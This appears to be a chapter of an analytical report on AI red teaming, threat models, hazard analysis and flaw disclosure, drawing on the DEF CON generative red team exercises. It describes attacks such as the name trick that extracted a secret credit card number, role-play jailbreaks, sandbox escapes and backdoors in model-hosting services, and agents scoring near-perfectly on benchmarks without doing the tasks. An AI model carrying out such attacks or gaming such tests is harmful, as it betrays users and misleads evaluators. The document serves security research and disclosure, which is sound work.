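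Misuse scenarios do have adversaries. In the biological scenario, the adversary is the would-be attacker, who has a goal, some knowledge and an account with an AI company. The asset is other people's lives. The scenario's links are the attacker's route, and the defences include guardrails, staff who watch for suspicious accounts, suppliers who check their customers and public health services. Shostack's four questions would apply unchanged. Khlaaf's contrast between protecting a system and protecting its surroundings doesn't separate these cases cleanly, because the attacker has to get past the system's defences to harm people outside it.

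That is a good defence of the companies' usage, although the developer controls only part of the route. It is a much weaker defence of DeepMind's accounts of future catastrophe, in which the danger comes from the model's own goals and need not involve an outsider. Researchers can say that the model is the adversary, but then the threat model has to describe what the model can reach and which controls restrict it. The DeepMind post was written to compare explanations of the risk and does not describe either.

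As with red teaming, defenders can also point out that the term is defined when it is used, and that a researcher reading a post about power-seeking AI is unlikely to expect a threat model in the security sense. Confusion is more likely inside companies that use both senses. OpenAI, for example, used security threat models to train GPT-Red, while its threat model for biology is about terrorists.

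The hardest objection for Khlaaf to answer is that her alternative, hazard analysis, needs a defined setting, which a general-purpose model hardly has. She acknowledges that the number of possible applications has made the risks of such models "intractable" to evaluate, and proposes assessing each intended use separately. That would suit a hospital that buys a model to summarise patients' notes. It would suit the model's developer less well, because helping with a biological attack isn't an intended use, and a person attempting one won't announce it. An assessor could add foreseeable misuse to the list of uses, but would then have to describe an actor, a goal and a route, which amounts to writing a misuse scenario.

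Khlaaf's scores also need probabilities, but her paper doesn't cover how to estimate them for AI hazards. She calls this an open problem, since designers decide how a model learns but not what it learns. A team filling in her table for the biological scenario could rate severity as "catastrophic" with some confidence but would have to guess at frequency. Even a trial with 153 people and a fully equipped laboratory left a wide range of possible effects for one link in that scenario.

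### What changes with the name

| Method | Starts from | Where the harm comes from | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security threat model | A system and what it protects | An attacker | Defences and accepted risks |
| Company misuse scenario | Someone who wants to cause mass harm | That person, with a model's help | A threshold of ability that triggers safeguards |
| Account of a future catastrophe | A way of building powerful AI | The AI's own goals, or many systems interacting | Priorities for research |
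| Hazard analysis | An application and the people it affects | Any condition that can lead to harm | Ranked hazards and safety requirements |

Suppose a developer is about to release a general model that many people will ask about medicines. A team that starts from adversaries will probably think of poisoners, while a team that starts from hazards will also think of a parent who asks about a child's dose and gets the adult one. The parent's case doesn't trigger the high formal thresholds in OpenAI's and Google's frameworks, though both companies say they deal with harms below those thresholds by other means.

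Calling the work hazard analysis wouldn't make the list of dangers complete. Khlaaf notes that safety engineers commonly struggle to identify every hazard. Gaps in the list matter more under Google's framework, because a model that reaches none of the thresholds counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release, and a danger has no threshold if nobody wrote a scenario for it.

The name also matters to customers. If the company with the email assistant asks its supplier for a threat model, it needs to know whether a stranger's message can make the assistant send out the customer list. The company would not learn this from a careful study of whether the underlying model could help a terrorist.

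## The objection that AI testing ignored established security method

Renaming AI red teaming "boundary testing" would satisfy critics who object to the term, but others object to the method. They say that security people learned over several decades that attacking a finished product is a poor way to make it secure, and that AI developers ignored this lesson.

In the March 2023 post presenting Khlaaf's paper, Trail of Bits wrote that suitable techniques already existed and only needed adapting to machine learning. CISA's *AI Red Teaming* also advises building on existing methods instead of inventing new ones. It treats AI red teaming as one part of software testing and evaluation, which developers have used for more than four decades.

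The critics disagree about which established techniques AI developers neglected. CISA points to software testing, and Khlaaf points to safety engineering. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon point to the routines of professional red teams, such as a written agreement on what the testers may attack. Gary McGraw, who spent much of his career in software security, points to the review of a system's design.

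### Penetrate and patch

"Penetrate and patch" is a dismissive name for an old way of securing software. A company finishes a product, someone breaks into it, and the company fixes the hole with a patch, a small correction to the code. The process repeats when someone finds another hole.

Buffer overflows, a notorious weakness of 1990s software, show what is wrong with this. Suppose a program sets aside memory for a 100-character name but never checks the length. An attacker enters 500 characters, and the extra ones spill into neighbouring memory, where they can change what the program does next. A penetration tester who discovers this can prove that the name field is dangerous, and a programmer can fix it in an afternoon. But the programmer may have made the same mistake in 39 other places, and the patch doesn't change the habit that produced it. Customers also have to install the patch,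 and attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was.

A test that finds nothing is hard to interpret. If a product has 40 flaws and a tester has an independent 5% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding none is $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%.

McGraw's career followed the move away from this approach. He recalls in *Interview with Gary McGraw* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024) that he knew nothing about security when he joined the software company Cigital. In 1995 the company had a US military research grant to look for buffer overflows automatically. His team first examined programs as they ran and later switched to static analysis, which examines code without running it. A static analysis tool can check all 40 places in one run.

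Static analysis still misses mistakes of design. A program that opens files from strangers while it has administrator privileges has a design flaw, even if every line of its code is correct. To find such flaws, someone has to go through the design part by part and ask what could go wrong with each. McGraw calls this architectural risk analysis, and it is closely related to the threat modeling that Microsoft's teams did with diagrams and STRIDE. He also concluded that the engineers behind the programming language Java had had nowhere to learn how to avoid security mistakes, so in 2001 he and John Viega published a textbook, *Building Secure Software*.

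Later standards covered how a company should work. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which McGraw helped create, records which security activities organisations carry out, so that a company can compare itself with others. It does not test products, so a company could carry out every activity listed and still sell software with a vulnerability.

The established methods reduce the number of mistakes but can't prove that none remain. The lawyer Stewart Baker makes a similar point about the whole security profession in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. In the 1960s, when several people could first use one computer at the same time, defence and intelligence customers wondered how to stop other users from seeing their secrets. Baker writes that six decades later the profession still has no full answer. It would be unfair to blame AI developers for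 lacking a proof of security that nobody else has. Security people still pay for penetration tests, as the European bank did, but they object to relying on them alone.

### McGraw's analysis of language models

Before he worked in security, McGraw studied AI in the 1980s, earned his doctorate under the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, and published on neural networks in 1989. After retiring, he co-founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small research group in Virginia, because he thought the people building the new neural networks were "completely clueless" about security.

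The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning published a risk analysis of machine learning in general in January 2020 and found 78 risks. Four years later it adapted the analysis to language models and found 81, according to its *BIML Results*. McGraw and three colleagues looked for risks in each of five parts of a language model: the raw data in the world, the inputs, the model, the procedure that produces an answer, and the outputs. The model part includes elements that only the developer controls, including the collection of training data, the learning algorithm and the evaluation.

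Of the 81 risks, 23 are inside this "black box", which is more than a quarter, as Dark Reading (2024) reported. Customers can do little about these risks because they usually don't know how the developer collected and cleaned the data. In the abstract of a conference talk, McGraw described the 23 as "screaming out for regulation", and in his report he suggests to regulators how to manage each one. The general idea is that the developer would state what data went into the model and how it was fine-tuned, which he compares to a food label.

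McGraw considers pollution of the training data the most important risk. Language models produce confident mistakes, people put the text online, and developers collect it to train the next models, which then repeat the mistakes. Another risk is that data sets have grown too large for anyone to check, so errors and deliberately planted material stay in. A tester who types hostile prompts may see a wrong answer without learning that bad data caused it. Pollution can also happen without an attacker, so in Khlaaf's terms it is a hazard. McGraw's idea of security evidently includes some of the problems Khlaaf wants to hand over to safety engineers.

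Prompt manipulation, the subject of most AI red teaming, is also on the list. McGraw finds it fun but "very much like pen testing", and says, "You cannot pen test your way to security." He says that red teaming a model to see whether it is safe is "a crock of shit". He was angry that the White House supported the 2023 hacking event at DEF CON, and he accuses NIST of believing that a system is secure if known attacks on it fail.

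In the interview he doesn't cite a NIST document that says this. Developers don't always claim so much either. OpenAI, for example, said its testing of GPT-4 was not comprehensive. A more modest version of the charge is that developers put too much effort into attacking models and too little into checking data and design. That is plausible but hard to verify, because developers publish much more about their red teams than about how they collect data. The list of 81 risks doesn't settle the question, because it comes from careful thought about how models work and doesn't measure how often anything goes wrong.

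"Penetrate and patch" describes much of AI red teaming. Ganguli and colleagues defined the practice to include retraining the chatbot, and OpenAI's GPT-Red automates the cycle of attack and repair. But retraining could be better than an ordinary patch if a model that learns to resist one attack also resists similar ones.

The national security specialist Natasha Bajema also thinks that developers rely too much on red teaming, but for a different reason. McGraw objects that developers took the wrong tool from cybersecurity. *How Red Teaming Goes Wrong in AI* (Bajema, 2024) argues that the most advanced models need a range of strategies, "not just a tool recycled from cybersecurity".

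### "No Security Meter for AI"

By May 2026 McGraw's Berryville Institute of Machine Learning was also attacking benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) rejects the idea that buyers can choose a secure model by picking the one with the highest security score. One of its two reasons is that benchmarks measure even ordinary abilities badly, partly because the published tasks end up in training data. The paper cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The researchers found ways to get nearly perfect scores on all eight without completing a single task.

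The other reason is that security is a property of a whole system. An assistant that sends company email on its own is less secure than one that needs an employee's approval, even if both use the same model and would get the same benchmark score. A model can also be good at security work without being secure. McGraw told Fortune (2026) in April that benchmarks confuse the two.

The institute compares AI security in 2026 with software security in 1998, when the industry focused on buffer overflows and penetration tests. Most security people now talk about prompt injection and AI red teaming. The institute expects that measuring a developer's working practices, as BSIMM does for software, will probably work for AI too. Until then, it recommends cleaning up training data and using good assurance processes, though it admits that none of this will produce a "security meter".

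The comparison with software security in 1998 describes where people direct their attention better than it describes what they know, because the methods developed since then are now in textbooks and some AI teams use them. The year is also only approximate. Adversa AI's *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, a security company's summary of other research, puts AI red teaming at the level of cybersecurity in about 2005.

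A week after the paper appeared, the well-known security writer Bruce Schneier recommended it in a blog post, *On AI Security* (Schneier, 2026), writing "Good report" and quoting the summary in full. His approval shows that the argument has support among prominent security people, but he added no argument of his own.

McGraw also has business interests in the subject, though they don't all favor the same side of the argument. At the time of the 2024 interview, he was an adviser to Irius Risk, which sells threat modeling software, and to Calypso AI, which sells protection for language models.

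### Testing the application as well as the model

Richard Harang of NVIDIA made a more practical version of the complaint at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. According to his abstract, which tl;dr sec reproduces, most research on the security of language models either deals with bias and offensive content or examines the model without the application around it. Fewer people had asked the traditional security questions of whether the whole application keeps secrets, protects its data from tampering, and stays available.

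Harang said that most of the "non-transferable risk" lies there, presumably risk that the company running the application can't pass on to someone else. NVIDIA had built dozens of applications with language models, and its AI red team had helped secure all of them. The abstract contains no figures and draws on one company's experience. A developer mainly worried that its model could help someone make a weapon may well find more of its risk in the model.

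Other work at the same conference supports Harang, though, because it found weaknesses that typing prompts into a chatbot would not have revealed. Hillai Ben-Sasson and Sagi Tzadik of the security company Wiz attacked services that run AI models for many customers, including Hugging Face and Replicate. They uploaded malicious models, broke through the barriers meant to contain them, and reached other customers' private models, data and prompts. They could also have planted backdoors in popular models that other people download.

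At BSides Las Vegas that week, Suha Sabi Hussain of Trail of Bits showed how bugs in the tools that load and handle model files let an attacker insert a backdoor. Her attack combined ordinary software weaknesses with weaknesses of models, so a team that knows only software security or only machine learning would probably miss part of it.

### Ninety-nine papers on AI and sixty-nine on cybersecurity

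The Carnegie Mellon researchers compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cybersecurity red teaming to try to count what the AI work was missing. They published the comparison in a 2025 technical report for the university's Software Engineering Institute, *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* Six of the report's seven authors then used its results in the position paper by Sinha and colleagues, so that paper's argument is not independent of the review.

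They noted which stages of a red team engagement each paper covered. No AI paper reported any of these four:

- Pre-engagement is the planning, when the client and the testers agree on goals, limits and which attackers to imitate.
- Scanning means finding out which machines and services a target has and which of them respond.
- In vulnerability analysis, testers decide which of the weaknesses they have found an attacker could use.
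- Cyber exploitation means breaking in through ordinary software, as the bank's testers did with an old password and a forgotten login page.

Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none of the cybersecurity papers did, so the security profession had neglected AI at least as much as AI researchers had neglected security.

Adversa AI gives further figures from the report. It says that 93 of the 99 AI papers dealt only with direct prompt attacks, about 1% examined training data, and none looked at the infrastructure that runs the model. These figures are second-hand and come from a company that sells AI red teaming. Its summary also puts the share of jailbreaking attacks at 85% in one place, while 93 out of 99 is 94%. But none of these figures conflicts with what Sinha and colleagues report.

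Chance is unlikely to explain why a review of 99 papers found none on the missing stages. If the papers were a random sample from a much larger literature, the share of that literature covering any one of these stages would be below about 3%, with 95% confidence. But some of the contrast may come from how people classify papers. An article about breaking into a network through an AI assistant could be classified as AI research and so never appear among the cybersecurity papers.

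A bigger problem with using the review as evidence of what companies do is that it covers research papers, while companies usually keep the reports of real engagements private. A researcher who has invented a new jailbreak writes about the jailbreak, and has no client with whom to agree on goals and limits. This can't fully explain why the AI papers covered fewer of the stages, because the cybersecurity papers were also research and covered more. Still, the review is a more reliable description of the literature than of professional practice.

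The profession's known record looks better. CSET points out that the idea of an "AI red team" is several years older than today's generative models. In the keynote where he complained that AI red teamers lacked an adversary, Sven Cattell also said that several "well oiled teams" had been managing AI risk for more than a decade. NVIDIA's red team worked on whole applications, and Google's simulated model theft. These teams clearly didn't ignore security methods, but their work doesn't show what less experienced teams did.

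The people who brought red teaming into AI policy knew it came from computer security, since the 2018 report on malicious use of AI listed it among computer security practices. But the report's 2020 successor said few developers had any expertise in threat modeling, which supports the critics' view of developers.

### Rules of engagement

Sinha and colleagues describe rules of engagement as promises between an organisation and the people testing its system. The organisation defines the scope, says which attackers worry it most, protects honest testers from legal trouble and allows them to publish after a delay. The testers stay within the limits and report weaknesses through agreed channels, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. For AI, the researchers would add that teams studying psychological harm should consult psychologists, that teams studying weapons should consult chemists or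 virologists, and that testers who regularly read disturbing material should get support.

Much of this is unnecessary for a researcher who attacks a downloadable model on a private computer, because there is no client and no live service to damage. Outsiders who test a commercial product do need such rules, and testing has neglected them, but the developers are largely responsible. Sinha and colleagues note that leading AI companies' terms of use often don't protect honest researchers, and a tester can't negotiate rules if the company offers none.

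### Imitating an adversary

A cybersecurity team studies particular attackers and copies their goals, resources and habits. Sinha and colleagues find little of this in AI red teaming. Jailbreak researchers often leave the attacker undescribed and compete for small gains in attack success rate. Some never ask whether the attacker could find the forbidden information with a web search, which would make a successful jailbreak matter much less.

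That is a fair criticism of the papers but not of all AI testing. Before GPT-4's release, OpenAI's weapons experts compared it with ordinary search engines, and the control group in the Boston biology trial had internet access. Both studies examined what an attacker would gain from the model, which jailbreak papers tend not to do. Company misuse scenarios also describe an attacker, though only in outline.

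AI testers have less to imitate than the bank's testers had. The firm that advised the bank could study gangs that had robbed similar banks, but there are few observations of criminals attacking AI systems, so a profile of such an attacker would contain a lot of guesswork. Sinha and colleagues accept speculative threat models if the models are thorough and realistic and the testers stick to them. The method doesn't apply to bias, where nobody is attacking.

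### Reviewing the design

Researchers were adapting design review to machine learning well before ChatGPT. McGraw's 2020 analysis was one example. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier and Baldwin, 2020) proposed that organisations assess their data, models and security controls against sets of factors to find which protections are weak or missing. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) dealt with risk in systems already in use.

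*STPA-SEC for AI* (2026), a set of slides from the Software Engineering Institute, applies a method that safety engineers and security specialists share. The analyst diagrams who or what gives commands in a system, then looks for commands that would cause a loss in certain circumstances. In a company's email assistant, for example, "send this message" is a dangerous command if the recipient is outside the company and no employee has approved it. The slides add attacks that older systems didn't face, such as malicious prompts, poisoned training data and patterns designed to make a classifier err.

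Researchers did not ignore design review, but there is much less evidence that developers of the largest models use it. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to question a design's assumptions from its earliest stage. An outsider can review the software around a model, but not the data inside it unless the developer provides access, as McGraw wants. Static analysis adapts badly to trained models because they consist mostly of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code.

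### Shared tools

Cybersecurity teams can build on existing tools such as Kali Linux, a free collection of hacking tools, and Metasploit, a library of ready-made attacks. Criminals can use these too, but Sinha and colleagues think they help defenders more, because they make weaknesses quicker to find and tests easier to repeat. Sinha and colleagues found that AI red-teaming tools were mostly research code, often not regularly maintained, and that they tested the model but not the software around it.

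Some companies have built tools that help teams test AI models systematically, including Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak, which Vectra AI's *AI red teaming explained* lists among the open-source options. Sinha and colleagues also mention commercial products but say it is unclear how many people use them. The field has been slow to adapt, but it has had only a few years to build tools.

Better tools won't make up for a poor choice of target. CSET writes that a tool's features determine who can use it and which threat models it can address. A tool that sends thousands of prompts to a model speeds up "penetrate and patch", but it won't detect that an email assistant has permission to write to anyone.

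Guidance on testing AI has grown faster than the tools for doing it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free advice on software security, has issued a guide to red teaming generative AI. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the guide combines traditional adversarial testing with methods specific to AI, and covers models, the systems that deploy them and the connections between the two. By April 2026, Fortune was reporting that companies faced overlapping frameworks and competing recommendations, with little agreement on where to start. People in the field had not settled whether guidance should cover what an AI system can do or what happens when someone uses it.

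## What counts as a flaw when a model has no specification

A form specified to accept ages 18 to 120 has a flaw if it accepts 17. Chatbots rarely have such a definite specification. Suppose a chatbot invents a court case. That is harmless if the user asked for a story, a known weakness if the developer warned that the chatbot makes things up, and a serious failure if the developer sold it as a research tool for lawyers. A tester who sees only the output can't tell which case applies.

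Sven Cattell objects that much AI red teaming has neither an adversary nor a standard to test against. He wants developers to state what a model should and should not do, and outsiders to report where the model departs from those statements. The two public exercises he helped run at DEF CON show the difference this makes.

### Mistakes, flaws and vulnerabilities

The 2023 executive order told testers to look for "flaws and vulnerabilities" and defined neither. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". The intent is the developer's statement of what the model is for and how well it should perform. The scope sets the limits, including known weaknesses that the developer doesn't expect to fix soon.

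The security researchers take their definition of a vulnerability from the CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the security profession's public catalogue of known weaknesses. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. That definition is the same for every product, but whether a model's behaviour is a flaw can depend on what its developer promised.

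A flaw can also exist without an attacker. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) describe two incidents in which lawyers gave courts documents citing cases that a chatbot had made up. Nobody had exploited the chatbot, but the lawyers, their clients and the courts were all harmed. McGregor and colleagues ask whether such harm reflects only the system's known failure rate or a deeper problem.

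Machine learning models make mistakes at some rate, so a single mistake usually isn't a flaw. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one message is of little use, and even thousands of missed messages may require only fresh training data. But a simple recipe for getting messages past the filter is worth reporting. Developers won't tolerate certain outputs even once, but most cases need individual judgement.

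This definition gives developers a lot of power over what counts as a flaw. Under it, a surveillance system that works as intended has no flaw, whatever it does to the people it watches. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that also covers breaches of an "implicit" policy on safety or security. This covers some of the cases the narrower definition leaves out, but someone then has to decide what the implicit policy was.

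### Twenty-one challenges in 2023

The first Generative Red Team exercise took place in August 2023. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight language models, according to the organisers' report, which OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces in part. Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* describes them working at 156 laptops in 50-minute sessions.

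The organisers set 21 challenges and linked each to a principle in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Their slides of early results, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list them all. Participants had to get a model to do a sum wrong, claim to be human, invent a place, recommend a bad security practice or describe a US law that doesn't exist. In the most popular challenge, the model held a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret. When Ben Bowman, a student, told it that his name was the card number on file and asked what his name was, the model gave him the number.

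The participants held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 of them as successes. Graders accepted 2,702 of these, or 42.3%, though the slides give the rate as 45.39%. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports success rates of 76% for faulty maths, 61% for false geography and 45% for legal misinformation. It gives 2,702 as the total number of submissions, so its percentages may be based on a different count from the one in the slides.

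These results are hard to interpret without knowing what the developers had promised. The credit card challenge is easy to judge because the organisers had supplied the secret and anyone could see that the model had given it away. The 76% for maths shows that the models could be bad at arithmetic, but whether that was a failure depends on if anyone had offered them for that use. The organisers, rather than the developers, wrote the challenges that served as a specification for the weekend.

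Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied a model with extra layers of protection. The published data don't show which company's model produced which answer. A combined success rate for all eight therefore doesn't describe any product a customer could buy.

The most successful methods were hard to tell from ordinary prompting, which complicates the idea of an attack. Participants asked the model to play a role or write a story, or confidently stated something untrue until it agreed. The organisers warned that users could lead a model into the same errors by accident while chatting with it and telling it about themselves.

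CyberScoop reported at the time that the organisers thought red teaming would be essential for the safe use of generative AI. But they already saw the difficulty with counting single failures. Cattell, Carson and Chowdhury wrote in the announcement of their conference talk, *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team*, that AI "is allowed to make a small amount of mistakes", and that this changes how people should look for bugs, report them and get paid for them. The 2023 contest still gave points for a single successful conversation.

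### Attacking the model card in 2024

The second exercise, in August 2024, had one target: OLMo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, combined with a second model, WildGuard, that filtered harmful requests and answers. Participants received a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The developers had deliberately filled it with claims too ambitious for OLMo to meet. To earn money, a participant had to show that one of those claims was false or that the card left out something important.

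McGregor and colleagues, who include the reports' judges, count 495 participants and 200 reports. The judges asked whether each report was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the documentation. DEF CON says the organisers paid $7,850 to 48 people, while McGregor and colleagues put the total at $7,400 out of a possible $10,000.

Most participants tried to get past the guardrails, as hackers at DEF CON usually do. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, most commonly because they contained a single example of a kind of failure the developers already knew about. On the first day the judges introduced two levels of payment, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants responded by submitting jailbreaks in bulk for $50 each, so at the end of the day the judges stopped paying for single jailbreaks.

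A conventional bug bounty pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, and one working attack is normally enough. McGregor and colleagues describe a security engineer who was annoyed when the judges refused his individual jailbreaks, and again when they stopped paying for them. After several conversations with them, he learned to show that a method worked in general, and he left with $2,350.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, won the prize for the best single report. He too began with a jailbreak. The new instructions on the second day confused him, because he didn't see how a flaw differed from a vulnerability. After talking to an organiser, he realised that his real target was the model card, which didn't specify whether OLMo was suitable for legal advice. He asked OLMo to summarise laws he had made up, such as a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation" that supposedly affected food trucks.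 OLMo replied with a bill number and a description of what the bill would do.

He had eight such prompts and statistics on how often each one worked. The judges asked for 20, so he wrote 12 more. The developers then added a warning to the card that OLMo might give professional advice by accident and could not replace a qualified professional.

An almost identical task had been available in 2023, when a participant could score by getting a model to invent one US law, but success then only added to a total. The 2024 result led the developers to change what they told users about the product, though they changed only the model card. McGregor and colleagues say this substantially reduces the chance that responsible users will repeat the lawyers' mistake, but they offer no measurement, and the change doesn't help a lawyer who never opens the model card.

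The judges also discovered a problem in their own set-up. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo to refuse, but OLMo could still answer. Inserting a fixed refusal would have been more cautious. Participants could not see this detail, so some of their reports were about how the organisers had connected the two models. This is why McGregor and colleagues want documentation to cover whole systems.

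### A flaw report with statistical proof

CSET reports that the OLMo card included a claim that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. A tester might suspect that the model refuses a smaller share of toxic questions about left-handed people.

One toxic answer doesn't disprove the model card's claim, which allows for 5%. If the model refuses exactly 95% of such questions, a person who asks 20 of them has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A screenshot of that answer would still look damning to most people.

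The tester therefore draws up 200 different toxic questions about left-handed people before seeing how the model answers any of them. The model refuses 180 and answers 20, a refusal rate of 90%. If the true rate were 95%, the expected number of answers would be 10. Treating the questions as independent, the chance of getting 20 or more is

$$P(X \ge 20) = \sum_{k=20}^{200} \binom{200}{k}\, 0.05^{k}\, 0.95^{200-k} \approx 0.0027$$

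or about 1 in 375. Bad luck is a poor explanation, so the tester has good evidence that the claim is false for this kind of question.

In the report template that Cattell and colleagues propose, the tester names the developer and the system, describes the problem, says whether it is a one-off or systematic, explains which claim in the card it contradicts, and attaches the questions with the model's answers. The developer can then run the same questions to check the report.

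The developer could still object that the tester may have tried other groups first and reported only the worst. With 20 groups and 200 questions each, there is about a 5% chance that at least one would look this bad by luck, even if the model met the claim for all of them. A fresh set of 200 questions about left-handed people would settle whether the result was luck. At DEF CON, the organisers recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could hide failed attempts.

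The other objection is about what the claim means. If 95% was an average over all minority groups, the claim could be true even if the model refused only 90% of questions about one small group. Shea-Blymyer asks whether such a result should change the card, which is not a question we can answer with statistics. A reader from that group would probably want to know about the lower refusal rate.

His own winning report needed less arithmetic. He chose his 20 prompts because they worked, so their success rates are weak evidence of how OLMo handles an ordinary lawyer's questions. The prompts did show that OLMo would readily invent laws for a type of user the card had not warned.

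### "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit"

In February 2025 DEF CON published its first *Hackers' Almanack*, a report for policymakers compiled with the University of Chicago. The chapter on AI is titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". It contains an excerpt by Cattell, followed by a separate policy statement with no named author. The two parts agree on much but differ in emphasis, and neither rejects red teaming as completely as the title does.

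Cattell writes that public red teaming of an AI model "is not possible", because the documentation of what models are supposed to do is fragmented and the evaluations in it are inadequate. He says model cards should provide this documentation but mostly don't. He also distinguishes red teaming, which looks for problems nobody has thought of, from evaluations, which check for known problems, like automated tests for ordinary software. When policymakers demand red teaming of AI, he says, they get evaluations labeled as red teaming.

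No team can write evaluations for everything people might do with a language model, and Cattell thinks a small group at Microsoft, Stanford, NIST or the EU will always miss some uses. Software companies invite outsiders to report problems the companies missed. Cattell wants the same for AI, and wants outsiders to be able to challenge the evaluations too. The made-up laws Shea-Blymyer reported show how this could work. The problem was unknown until he reported it, and afterwards the developers had 20 prompts they could run on every new version.

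OLMo's documentation supports the complaint about fragmentation. McGregor and colleagues mention that participants didn't receive another document that had already ruled out legal advice. This probably happens elsewhere too, since OLMo is one of the most openly documented language models and the event was designed around its documentation.

Some flaws can be identified without a specification, so "not possible" is too strong. No one needs a model card to know that a chatbot shouldn't reveal a stranger's credit card number. A specification matters most where reasonable people disagree about what the model should do, as they do about most of the risks that AI red teaming papers study.

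Cattell also blames the wider security community, which he says "does not understand AI security". Its members treat a successful break as proof of failure, but he assumes every model will always be breakable and says the aim is to make each break "expensive and short lived". A useful report therefore has to show, with statistics, that the model's defences are too easy to get past in a situation the developer meant it to handle. By that standard, the security engineer's first jailbreaks at DEF CON were of very little use, though he had done nothing other security engineers would consider wrong.

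The policy statement emphasizes design more than disclosure. It says that "a collection of great hacks has not resulted in systems being made secure", and calls for deciding systematically what an AI system should do before building and testing it, with attacks as one part of the testing. The Almanack's summary adds that the field must move beyond "penetrate and patch", which McGraw also criticizes. Adam Shostack writes in the introduction that the DEF CON community expects shocking language to come with demonstrable facts. The chapter gives facts about one exercise, but none that measure how much red teaming has improved security.

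The difference in emphasis is clearest on medical devices. Cattell likes how they are regulated because, as he describes it, the law calls for vague "best efforts" before release and sets detailed rules for handling reports afterwards. The policy statement replies that the US Food and Drug Administration has 48 pages of guidance on topics including secure design and threat modeling. A developer who followed only Cattell's description could do too little before release.

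### Khlaaf's operational design domain

Khlaaf had reached a similar conclusion from safety engineering in 2023. Her operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which a system should work, also gives testers something to test against. Analysts look for harm under those conditions whether or not anyone made a promise, whereas a flaw report based on the kind of model card Cattell wants shows that the developer broke a promise recorded in the card.

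Khlaaf lists law as one of the areas that need their own risk assessment, because the same fault can have different causes and consequences in different areas. An invented statute can lose someone a case, for example, though inventing facts is harmless in a short story. Her assessors would also record who uses the answers, who is affected by them, and what any human checker is supposed to do. She is wary of developers who point to a "human in the loop" without saying what that person's job is. A lawyer's review is a safeguard if the lawyer looks up every citation, but not if they only sign the document.

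An analyst working this way might also ask what happens when the model gives correct legal help to a landlord who wants to frighten a tenant. The analyst would consider this a hazard but could not report it as a flaw, because the model would be doing exactly what is described in its model card.

McGregor and colleagues describe the same choice using two terms from computer security, denylist and allowlist. A developer who uses a denylist permits every use except those that turn out to be unsafe. The new warning about legal advice was an entry on a denylist. With an allowlist, the developer names the uses it supports, and users should assume that it supports no others. Safety engineering is more like an allowlist, since engineers collect evidence that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Developers of language models mostly advertise general ability and add exceptions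 later.

### How software companies handle reports from outsiders

Suppose a researcher finds that an accounting program lets strangers read customers' invoices. Under coordinated disclosure, she tells the company privately and gives it time, commonly ninety days, to fix the problem before she publishes. The company can protect its customers, and the researcher gets some protection from legal trouble because following the procedure shows good faith.

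The weakness also gets a CVE number, so that everyone discussing it knows they mean the same one. The non-profit MITRE has run the catalogue since 1999 and authorises other organisations to issue numbers for their own areas. The Apache Software Foundation, for example, handles reports about its projects, and a researcher who disagrees with its decision can appeal to MITRE. Separate systems identify the affected products, classify the type of weakness and score its severity. The severity scores come from CVSS, although Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* describes CVE as rating severity.

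Some problems with AI products fit this procedure well. A vulnerability in an assistant's ordinary software can get a CVE number like any other. Researchers who found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT told OpenAI privately and waited the usual 90 days before publishing.

Some flaws in machine learning systems don't fit the CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues knew of only two CVE entries for machine learning systems themselves, rather than the software around them. Researchers who bypassed Cylance's malware detector received a notice from CERT, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, but no CVE number. A biased hiring program doesn't breach confidentiality, integrity or availability in the usual sense, so a report about it has no place in the catalogue. Companies also often change hosted models without telling users, so someone who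 reports a flaw may be unable to reproduce it later.

### Disclosure for flaws

Cattell and colleagues keep the shape of coordinated disclosure but judge each report against the developer's own card. A report goes through these steps:

1. The reporter sends the developer a set of inputs, the outputs that the model should not have given, and an argument that they contradict the card.
2. The developer checks that the model really behaves this way.
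3. The developer decides whether the behaviour is within the card's scope and violates its intent. It can also reject the report because the examples are statistically biased.
4. If the developer rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel.
5. An accepted flaw gets a public number, and the developer keeps the examples for testing later versions.

They consider the panel the main component. With ordinary software, a researcher whose report the vendor rejects can publish a working attack and let others judge. With a model, the evidence is a sample, and someone with a political motive could select examples that make a fair model look biased. The developer could also dismiss a sound report by claiming to have better data. A panel could examine the developer's confidential data and decide who is right. *Building Trust* (2024) also proposes a central, neutral body, but only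 to track safety hazards and assign the numbers. Reporters and model providers would analyse each issue themselves.

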